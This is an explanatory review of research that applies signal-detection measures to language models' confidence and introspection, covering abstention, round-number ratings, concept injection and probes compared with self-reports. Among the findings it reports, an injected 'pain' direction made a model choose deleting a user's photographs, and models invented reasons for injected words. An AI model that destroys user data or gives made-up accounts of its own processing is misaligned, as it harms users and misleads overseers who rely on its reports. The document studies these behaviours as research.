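A model's confidence could be informative without affecting the model's behavior. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They measured four models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with an extra option to abstain. The models tended to abstain where their earlier confidence had been low. Confidence had about ten times as much influence as the other factors the researchers considered, such as the question's topic and wording.

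They also changed Gemma 3 27B's internal activity directly. Adding the pattern that distinguishes high-confidence from low-confidence answers made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more, so confidence at least partly causes the decision to answer or abstain. Token probabilities and stated confidence each helped predict abstention, but stated confidence was worse at predicting which answers were right.

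Acting on confidence is easier than applying a stated threshold to it. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, asked Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, which of two patches of visual noise had the higher contrast. They then told it to withhold any answer with less than a 60% chance of being correct. The model withheld 88% of its answers, and 99.95% of those it gave were right. But 91% of the withheld answers were also right, so at most about 22% of them could have had less than a 60% chance of being correct. The model ranked its answers well but set the cut-off too high. The researchers chose 60% because looser instructions made the model answer almost every time and stricter ones made it abstain almost every time.

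Models can also adjust their decisions without being asked about confidence. When the prompt described one of the two answers as risky, GPT-5 needed stronger evidence before giving that answer. Servajean and Servajean found that GPT-5's criterion in the missing-word task moved from −1.43 to 0.77 when the risk switched from one answer to the other. DeepSeek's criterion in the tone task moved only from 0.14 to 0.31.

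### Three round numbers

Any study of stated confidence near a threshold also has to account for models' tendency to use only a few numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, the models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common ratings accounted for 78% to 92% of its total. Gemini reported 100 for 68% of its answers and was right on about 79% of those. In one of Kumaran's tests, Gemma 4 reported 100 for more than 98% of its answers.

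A model could work out exactly how confident an ideal observer would be, but report "95" if the result is above 90% and "80" otherwise. Rounding like this can make a gradual decline look like a collapse.

| d′ | Answers rated 95 | AUROC2 with exact ratings | AUROC2 with two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 1.35 (threshold) | 18% | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 48% | 0.80 | 0.72 |

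At a d′ of 0.5, the model gives every answer the same rating and seems to have no insight, even though its private estimates are perfect. It also looks 20 points overconfident, because it reports 80% and is right 60% of the time. Meta-d′ can in principle correct for a coarse scale, but not when every answer has the same rating. With a different cut-off, the apparent loss of insight would occur at a different d′. A sudden drop in a graph of stated confidence may therefore reflect which numbers the model tends to report more than how well it can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

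Dai and Wang found that rating confidence from 0 to 20 raised GPT-5.2's M-ratio from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89. These small gains suggest that the scale matters, but they don't show what share of the evidence confidence used, because the ratios were calculated from tables of correctness against confidence, the method that Cacioli rejects.

The preference for round numbers is hard to remove. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of the ratings were still multiples of five, even though only about a fifth of the numbers on that scale are. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's ratings fell well outside the range. Token probabilities vary smoothly and avoid the problem, but many companies don't give users access to them.

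### Efficiency across graded difficulty

*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) presented models with patterns at many levels of contrast, asked whether they could detect anything, and fitted a psychometric curve to the answers. It defined a model's detection threshold as the contrast at which the model says "yes" half the time. This threshold depends on the model's criterion for saying "yes" as well as its sensitivity, and the curves contain no information about confidence.

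The contrast experiment with the two noise patches comes closer to what is needed. Kumaran and colleagues varied the difference between the patches in small steps, using tens of thousands of images per model. A model always produces the same output for an identical image, so they generated new random noise for each image. This added the variation that a human observer's nervous system produces on its own. They measured confidence as the gap between the two answers' internal scores, which the model uses to compute token probabilities.

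In most cases the gap behaved as it would for an ideal observer. It predicted which answers were right even among images of similar difficulty. As the difference in contrast grew, the gap widened for right answers and narrowed for wrong ones, which is the X-pattern that Fleming and Daw describe. The pattern also appeared when models judged which of two cities had the larger population, although Qwen got only 62% of those comparisons right. Gemma 3 12B was an exception on the contrast task, where its gap stayed level for wrong answers.

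The X-pattern did not appear when the researchers blurred pictures of simple objects and asked, for example, whether two groups contained the same number. For wrong answers, the gap stayed level or widened slightly as the picture got clearer. Kumaran and colleagues do not count this against the ideal-observer account, because blur removes information without favouring either answer, and nobody knows what the ideal observer would do with such a picture. That is reasonable, but it leaves the account having passed its strictest test only on simple comparisons.

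These data cannot show how efficient the models' confidence is. The sign of the gap determines the answer and its size determines the confidence, so no information can be lost between the two. If the evidence is normally distributed, the M-ratio has to be close to 1 at every contrast. The experiment also doesn't show whether the models take the quality of their evidence into account, as an ideal observer would. A model that reported the raw strength of its evidence would still produce the X-pattern, but it would be too confident when the evidence was unreliable.

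Nobody seems to have published the M-ratio of one model's stated confidence at several fixed difficulty levels, which would be the most useful measurement. The noise patches would suit this well, because researchers could choose contrasts at which the model is right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, ask for its confidence in each answer, and compare the M-ratios. To avoid round-number confidence ratings, they could also show the model two of its answers and ask which is more likely to be right, as Balsdon and colleagues did with people.

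Testing at the 60% level would take many trials. With 10,000 trials on the missing-word task, the 95% interval for Mistral's meta-d′ extended about 0.14 either way. At 60% correct, d′ is only 0.5, so an error of that size would change the M-ratio by 0.28. Reducing this to 0.1 would take nearly 80,000 trials at that level alone. No person could complete that many, but Kumaran and colleagues already collected 63,500 from each of two models on the contrast task.

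## Whether models can report weak changes in their own processing

In concept injection, researchers cause the internal event that the model has to report, so they can make it as weak as they like. This makes the method more like a threshold experiment than any test of knowledge is.

### How concept injection works

A language model passes text through a stack of processing stages called layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, and these numbers are the model's internal activity. To find the pattern for "bread", Anthropic's experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* recorded a model's activity just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activity for other words. The researcher then multiplied the difference, called the concept vector, by a chosen strength and added it at one layer:

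altered activity = ordinary activity + strength × concept vector

Researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts", then ask whether it detects one and what it is about. The injection starts just before the question and lasts through the reply.

A reply counts as a success only if it is coherent, answers yes and then names the right concept. The "yes" has to come first so that the model cannot have inferred the injection from the concept word in its own text.

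Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, succeeded on about 20% of injections at the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the model. It gave no false alarms in 100 sham trials. The low success rate may reflect a strict criterion for saying "yes". With 100 sham trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Even at 3%, a hit rate of 20% gives a d′ of 1.0, enough for an unbiased observer to be right 69% of the time.

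In a second experiment, the researcher put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", in the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually called it an accident. When the researcher also injected "bread" into the activity that preceded the word, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes invented a reason for it. The model therefore seems to compare its words with its earlier activity. The effect was strongest slightly past the middle layer, a different layer from the one that worked best in the first experiment, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

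### Strength as the stimulus

Injection strength is analogous to the contrast of a grating in a vision experiment. At low strengths, Opus 4.1 usually reported that nothing had happened, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that such injections may be "below threshold". Detection worked best at strengths of 2 and 4. At higher strengths, the injected concept dominated the response, and a model with "dust" injected described a faint speck of dust instead of reporting an injected thought.

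More contrast makes a grating easier to see, but a strong injection damages the model that has to report it. Detection therefore rises with injection strength and then falls, and only the rising part of this curve is comparable to a psychometric function. If a study tests a single strength, that strength may be on either side of the peak.

Models also detect some concepts more readily than others. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested 500 concepts on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, and divided them into two groups by detection rate. At the same strength, the model detected concepts in the first group 66% of the time and those in the second 9% of the time, which implies about 37% overall. As with the software tasks near GPT-5's limit, the average is middling although many of the cases are not borderline. A proper threshold experiment would have to adjust the strength separately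 for each concept.

Whether a model detects a change depends on more than the change's size. Opus 4.1 detected no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and at that length it detected only 9 in 100.

### Sensitivity and willingness to say "yes"

Before it was trained to be an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect an injection on 42% of trials that had none, and no more often on trials that did. It could tell the two apart only after later training. In another open model, whose developers released a copy from each training stage, this ability came from training on pairs of better and worse replies, and training on example replies alone did not produce it.

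*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also traced part of the mechanism in Gemma. Some internal features respond more strongly to stronger injections and suppress other features that produce "no" by default. This default works much like a criterion, because a weak injection may register internally without overcoming it.

When the researchers removed the pattern of activity that makes Gemma refuse requests, its hit rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false-alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. They concluded that refusal training hides much of the ability. But Gemma may have become more willing to say "yes" without becoming more sensitive. Its d′ afterwards was 1.8. Its earlier d′ would have been 1.9 if its true false-alarm rate was 0.1%, or 1.1 if that rate was 1%. A separate adjustment that the researchers trained into the model raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without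 adding false alarms, so a greater willingness to say "yes" is a much less likely explanation for that result.

In these experiments, the injection is still active while the model answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed it before asking the question. They injected a concept only during a first exchange with fixed wording. The injection could still affect the answer because a model stores its processing of earlier text and reuses it later. The model could not be reacting to an ongoing injection, and the text contained no clue.

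With no further information, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt included a document on how a model could access its earlier states, the probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. The table treats these probabilities as hit and false-alarm rates.

| Model and condition | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B before assistant training | 41.7% | 42.3% | 0.0 |
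| Gemma 3 27B after it | 10.8% | 0% | about 1.1 to 1.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B without the refusal pattern | 63.8% | 7.3% | 1.8 |
| Qwen 32B, no document | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| Qwen 32B, with the document | 39.9% | 0.8% | 2.2 |

Instructions easily change how readily a person says "yes", but they should not make a faint grating much more visible. For Qwen, the document changed sensitivity (d′) itself. Other models responded differently. The same document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen 32B reached its best accuracy, 84%, when it was asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient and the document was meaningless filler. A detection threshold measured with one prompt therefore depends on both the model and the prompt.

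Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also converted the activity at each layer into word probabilities. After an injection, "yes" became almost certain around layer 60 of 64, but its probability dropped sharply in the last few layers. The model can therefore answer "no" even though "yes" was the likely answer a few layers earlier.

### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Models are far more likely to report an injection than to name the injected concept correctly. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B detected 4% to 54% of the injections but named the right concept in 1% to 14% of trials.

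Of the model's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". Even with "apple" excluded, the wrong guesses were common, concrete and pleasant words rather than words related to the injected concept. If the model had partial access to the concept, we might expect related guesses, such as "toast" when the researchers injected "bread".

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly but not its content. They argue that when a model does name the right concept, the injection has simply pushed it towards that word. In support, they report that making Qwen say the concept word before the question raised its correct naming by 18 percentage points and its detection by 11 at the most favourable layers. They compare their account to Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 theory that people notice something has happened in their minds and then make up a plausible story about it.

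Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more sensitivity to content. After the injection had ended, their model had to pick the injected concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine. Just before the final layers, its activity indicated the right number 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that a lingering effect of the injection could produce such choices without the model recognizing it, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their data can't rule this out.

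Detection and identification should therefore have separate thresholds, and an experimenter who requires both, as Anthropic did, will measure the higher one.

### A general shift towards "yes"

Injecting a concept might also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Anthropic tested this by asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, and injections did not increase its "yes" answers.

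A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, failed the same test. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) asked it whether it detected a thought and whether humans can breathe underwater, and measured how far injections raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" on each question. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were practically identical (a correlation of 0.999). The shift on the first question grew with injection strength, as detection should, so without the second question it could have been mistaken for detection.

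Injections can also bias large models toward affirming unrelated claims. At many layers, an injection made Qwen3-235B as likely to claim that *another* model had received a thought as that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on layers where claims about another model were rare. Even at one of these layers, the model claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it made either of these claims, so the bias explains only part of its ability to detect them.

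An injection also seems to affect answers most when they were already uncertain. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' controls, answers to obvious questions hardly changed, but answers to questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 26 percentage points. The largest shift for the question about injections was 39 points.

Perception researchers keep a general preference for "yes" from affecting results by using forced choice, in which the observer has to say which of several displays contained the stimulus. Hahami and colleagues altered a model's processing of one of five sentences and asked the model which one it was. With the best combination of layer and strength, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was right about 65% of the time and one with 8 billion about 88%. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

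The results from the best combination of layer and strength overstate how well the models did overall. Averaged over all layers and strengths, the larger model found the altered sentence among ten in 17% of trials, against 10% expected from guessing. When it had to say which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, it averaged 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had models choose between ten marked positions and "none", and scored only the first token of the answer. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters picked the right position in 44% to 66% of altered trials and answered "none" in 63% to 89% of unaltered trials. The researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best, so the figures would be lower for ordinary concepts. Random vectors of the same length produced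 results below chance.

They also found one group of components for whether a model reports a change and another for where it reports the change. When they reset the first group to its unaltered state, the models tended to answer "none", even though the second group still carried the location. So a model may have located a change and still deny that there was one.

Llama 3.1 8B took part in this experiment and averaged 44%. Its answers to a yes-or-no question would have suggested no access at all.

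### Ratings that follow the question

Some researchers ask models for a number instead of a yes or no. *Don't Ask* studied eight open models in 800 ten-turn conversations. For each of four states, such as happiness and focus, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the state from a model's internal activity. After each turn, they asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9, for example on how happy it was.

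The researchers read the probe both before and after the question that asked for a rating. Where a rating and a probe were positively related, the probe explained 2% of the variation in the ratings when read before the question and nearly 14% when read after it. The question moved the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far.

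Asking a model to rate its state can change that state, so the rating might be accurate for the state afterward but useless as a measure of the state before. This problem is worst for small changes. Over a whole conversation, the average probe scores drifted by only 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, and for three of the four states the ratings drifted in the opposite direction.

The ratings are still not arbitrary. Pushing a model's activity along a probe's direction moved the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But a rating was usually related to some other state's probe at least as strongly as to its own, so a lower happiness rating may reflect a change that has little to do with happiness.

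### Eight open models at chance

Emilio Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* provides the largest body of negative evidence, with more than 78,000 measurements on eight open models of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. While a model worked on an ordinary test question, Ferrara set part of its activity to zero, rescaled it, added noise to it or replaced it. He then asked the model whether anything had changed. Unlike injected concepts, these alterations have no content to name, so the main test is only whether the model can detect them.

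The most precise test used 11,216 pairs of altered and sham trials with two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B. The AUROC for telling altered trials from sham ones was 0.5007, and d′ was 0.004. The data rule out an advantage over guessing of 0.15 percentage points or more. A smaller test of all eight models also gave a d′ of zero, but it had only 10 to 94 usable pairs per model, and two of the models gave no readable answer in about four out of five trials. A third test, which varied the depth and component of the alteration in three models, gave a d′ of 0.02.

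Qwen and Mistral both performed at chance. Qwen always reported that nothing had changed. In the eight-model test, Mistral reported a change in 95% of altered trials and 90% of sham trials.

The models' activity nevertheless contained information about whether a trial had been altered, which their reports did not reflect. A probe, a simple classifier trained on 144 recordings of this activity, distinguished altered trials from sham ones in 48 new recordings with 95.8% accuracy for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral. At later layers, closer to where the answer forms, it made no errors.

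Ferrara also trained a copy of Qwen to report such changes. The trained copy correctly identified all 100 sham trials and all 100 alterations, which were of a kind used in training but in new directions. Its d′ was 5.15, about the highest value possible with 100 trials of each kind. The test can therefore detect a signal when there is one, and a model can learn to report it, but the result cannot show that the original Qwen already had some access to such changes.

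The original Qwen's confidence weakly separated altered trials from sham ones (area under the curve 0.647), though its answers did not. This was the highest of eight results, so luck may have inflated it, although the interval from 0.57 to 0.72 excludes the chance value of 0.5.

In the control trials, Ferrara pushed the activity in a random direction. GLM-4-9B reported a change in 38% of these trials, compared with 7% of trials with the main alterations and under 5% of sham trials. He interprets the difference as a reaction to disturbance in general, without access to the particular object that was altered. That is reasonable, but the question was whether anything had changed, so reporting a change in the control trials was correct. Taken at face value, GLM's rates for random directions and sham trials give a d′ of about 1.4. The finding that reports were at chance therefore applies to the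 main alterations and may not hold for every disturbance.

Model size cannot fully explain why these results differ from the positive ones, since Zou and colleagues had success with a 4-billion-parameter model. The kind of alteration and the form of the question probably matter more.

### A state that affects choices but not reports

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, repeated the test with named states. Earlier researchers had found a direction in models' activity that separates descriptions of pain from those of fear, sadness and other unpleasant things. The direction is named for what those texts describe, and the name doesn't show whether a model feels anything.

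He added this direction at four strengths while models answered neutral questions, then asked them to choose among pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotion, and nothing. In 35 of 36 combinations of smaller model, wording and strength, the model never chose pain in 120 trials. In the remaining combination it chose pain four times, compared with three times when it could see only the text it had written under the injection. A probe at the point where the report begins distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy.

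Adding the pain direction also changed what the models did. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, it chose deletion 80% to 83% of the time with the pain direction added, compared with 16% to 29% with the sadness direction.

Ferrara removed the injection before most of the reports. When he kept it on at about the strength used in earlier work, models still named pain in fewer than 2% of trials. The failure to report the injected state was less complete for fear. At the highest strength, Qwen2.5-7B named fear in 37% of reports about itself, but in only 8% of its judgements of a neutral passage by somebody else while the same injection was active.

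Training helped again, but mainly with the states it covered. Trained copies named these states correctly on every new task, but they named states outside their training correctly at most 6% of the time.

### The comparison with blindsight

An unreported state that affects a model's choices may seem like blindsight, but a probe's ability to read that state is a poor basis for the comparison. A blindsight patient makes the correct guesses himself, whereas a probe is an outside instrument, like a computer that works out from a brain scan what a person was shown. Such instruments can read information that is present in a brain or a model but not available for any decision.

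The photograph experiment is closer because the model's choices depended on the injected state, but those choices were not attempts to identify anything. The pain direction may simply make destructive options more likely, much as alcohol can make someone reckless without helping them judge how drunk they are.

Forced-choice tests provide the best parallel between humans and models. Llama 3.1 8B can identify an altered position much better than chance, but its "yes" answers to a question about injected thoughts carry no information. In the debate over unconscious perception in humans, a similar gap may arise only because people have a strict standard for saying they saw something. These models' tendency to answer "no" by default could have the same effect.

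To test whether a model can discriminate weak changes without detecting them, researchers would need to ask it, on the same trials, which of two passages was altered and whether each one was altered. At each strength of alteration, they would record the probability the model gives to "yes" for each passage, since that probability can vary even when the answer is always "no". If the model chose the altered passage more often than chance at strengths where the probability of "yes" was the same for both passages, it would be discriminating without detecting. Content-agnostic detection is the opposite case, in which the model detects a change but cannot identify it.

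### Dividing the report's d′ by a probe's

A model may report weak changes in its processing less accurately because the internal signal is weak, or because it monitors weak signals less well. The report's d′ falls in both cases. To distinguish them, researchers could divide the report's d′ by a probe's d′ on the same trials. This ratio resembles the M-ratio, with the probe's d′ as an estimate of the available evidence.

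In an example with invented numbers, a model reports a change in 60% of altered trials at medium strength and 30% of sham trials, while a probe detects a change in 80% and 20%. The report's d′ is 0.25 + 0.52 = 0.78 (from unrounded values), and the probe's is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. The ratio is 0.78/1.68 = 0.46.

The next table extends the example to three strengths. All its numbers are illustrative. Each of the last three columns gives the report's d′, followed by the ratio.

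| Strength | Probe's d′ | The signal is the limit | Monitoring fails near threshold | No access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.80 | 0.37 (0.46) | 0.08 (0.10) | 0.00 (0.00) |
| Medium | 1.68 | 0.78 (0.46) | 0.78 (0.46) | 0.02 (0.01) |
| Strong | 3.00 | 1.38 (0.46) | 1.80 (0.60) | 0.03 (0.01) |

If the ratio is constant, the reports reflect the same share of the signal at every strength and get worse only because the signal weakens. If the ratio drops at low strengths, monitoring loses additional information near the threshold. If the ratio is near zero at every strength, the reports do not reflect the change at all.

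The published results allow only a rough calculation. If the probe's errors in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* were evenly divided between misses and false alarms, its d′ was about 3.5 for Qwen and 1.35 for Mistral. The reports had a d′ of about 0.02 in both models, so the ratios are roughly 0.005 and 0.016. The ratio is higher for Qwen's confidence, at 0.15, because its area of 0.647 corresponds to a d′ of 0.53. These figures combine different sets of trials and cannot show how the ratio changes with strength. In the pain experiments, reports almost never named the state at any of four strengths, which fits the last column best, but the probe's accuracy there is an average over strengths.

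The ratio depends on the quality of the probe. A probe can miss information because of its method or training examples, so its d′ is a lower limit on what the activity contains, and the true ratio may be smaller than the measured one. If the probe misses more at low strengths, the measured ratio there will be too high and could hide a real failure of monitoring. The strengths also have to be low enough for the probe to make some errors, because a probe that makes none, as at the later layers in Ferrara's experiment, has no finite d′.

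The probe also has an unfair advantage if it was trained on examples of the change it must detect, because the model isn't told what to look for. Suppose an observer watches 100 independent channels, one for each possible concept, and answers "yes" when the highest reading passes a limit that gives 10% false alarms. As the change gets weaker, a probe that reads only the relevant channel has a d′ of 5, 3 and then 1, while the observer's d′ is about 3.3, 1.3 and 0.09. The ratio of the observer's d′ to the probe's therefore falls from 0.65 to 0.45 to 0.09. This looks like a failure of self-monitoring near threshold, even though the observer monitors every channel perfectly. Researchers could avoid this problem by testing the probe on concepts that were not in its training, or by telling the model which concept to look for.

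The numerator needs as much care. If injections make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, they raise hits but not false alarms, which would produce a positive ratio even if the model had no access to the change in its processing. Researchers would have to show that the same injections don't affect answers to control questions, or use forced choice for both the model and the probe. If a model answers "no" on every trial, they should calculate its d′ from the probability it gives to "yes", since that probability can reveal a signal too weak to change the answer.
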